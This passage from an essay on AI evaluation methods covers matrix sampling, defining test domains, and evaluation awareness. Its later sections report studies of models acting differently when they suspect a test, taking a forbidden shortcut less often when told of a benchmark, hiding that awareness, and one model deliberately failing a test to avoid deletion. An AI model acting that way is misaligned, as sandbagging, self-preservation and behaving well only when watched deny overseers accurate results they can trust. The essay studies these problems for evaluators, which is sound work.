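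Matrix sampling would also be useful for an industry-wide estimate, though it isn't for comparing individual models. Suppose the survey has 420 items and the same variances as the school example, 0.04 between items and 0.15 for the residual. If all 30 models answer every item, their average has a standard error of about 1.0 point. If each model instead answers 14 items of its own, the standard error is about 2.1 points. That is still precise enough to show large changes, and a developer with one model in the survey sees only 14 items instead of 420. A single model's score would have a standard error of about 12 points, so even leaked results would rank the models poorly.

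The average can hide the result that matters most. If 29 models can't help a user plan a serious attack and one succeeds 90% of the time, the average success rate is 3%. The average also depends on which models the survey includes, because adding several small ones would lower it without making the strongest any less capable. If legislators were about to regulate dangerous abilities, every developer might benefit from a low average.

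Governments therefore need results for individual models as well. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute tests leading systems before and after release and works with their developers to strengthen safeguards. It could hardly help a developer strengthen safeguards without knowing which model had failed. An anonymous average would help track the industry, but buyers and regulators would still need results for named models, which restore developers' incentive to prepare for the test.

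### Who decides what a model should know

An examiner who draws school questions at random can use the national curriculum to define what they should cover. General-purpose models have no equivalent, which weakens the case for random sampling more than any problem with secrecy does. Without an agreed domain, an evaluator can draw items at random from a bank and still not know what the result represents.

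Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing subjects with an established authority. Burkert and colleagues included a language only if an academy, government body or similar institution sets its written standard and educated native speakers broadly agree on what is correct. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. They acknowledge that these rules favour languages with institutional support, and that judging whether a standard is settled can be politically sensitive. The rules give evaluators a clear answer key, but the resulting test doesn't measure how models handle the excluded languages.

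People who agree on the rules also still need to choose which questions to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the deliberately difficult grammar items, 0.36, and scored 0.94 on more ordinary errors. Both scores are sound, but someone has to decide how much each kind of error should count. *NitiBench+* gives 17 areas of law roughly equal weight by taking 29 or 30 test questions from each. A firm that mostly handles tax cases would need different proportions.

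Even in schools, an official curriculum doesn't guarantee a representative test. Speaking and listening are part of the English curriculum, but the exams Wiliam describes don't test them. Schools do have someone with the authority to set the curriculum, though, and the public can argue about it. No one has that authority over what a general-purpose model should be able to do. A random sample of test items is therefore most convincing for a narrow job that a buyer or profession can describe, such as answering questions about British tax law, and least convincing as a measure of general intelligence.

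### Knowing that it is a test

Wiliam thinks pupils must know when someone is assessing them. A mathematics lesson showed what Leicester, the football captain, knew about coin tosses, while a match would have shown how he behaved. It is worth finding out both what an AI model knows and how it behaves, but they need different tests.

Most tests of ability suffer little if the model recognises that it is being tested, because the evaluator wants its best work, as an examiner does from a pupil. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests of conduct, which are meant to show what a model does when it has a chance to cheat or cause harm, because a model that behaves well only when observed will pass them.

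Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's investigators examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, they found evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

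*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make an ordinary conduct score hard to trust.

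A model can recognise that a scenario is artificial even if the scenario is unpublished and has never been used, just as a pupil can recognise an exam without having seen the questions. Evaluators also can't rely on the model to mention its suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

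Tests of ability can be unreliable too. IAPS also describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Unlike pupils who underperform because a test doesn't matter to them, the model did so because the result had consequences for it. An evaluator checking for dangerous abilities has to consider that a model may be underperforming on purpose, which a random draw of secret questions would not reveal.

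One response is to build the test from ordinary use, for example by drawing past customer requests at random and removing personal details. This would make random sampling useful again, because items taken from normal work would look like normal work. However, ordinary requests rarely offer the chance to do something seriously harmful, so the evaluator would still have to invent the most important cases.

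The other response is to train models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage. Wiliam would not want this for children, because he says pupils need chances to take risks and will play safe if anything they do might count towards a score. For an AI agent with access to a company's files, playing safe all the time is much closer to what its owner wants. Evaluators can check whether a model behaves consistently by repeating peralice's comparison on many kinds of task, though the difference will look smaller than it is if the model suspects a test before anyone mentions one.
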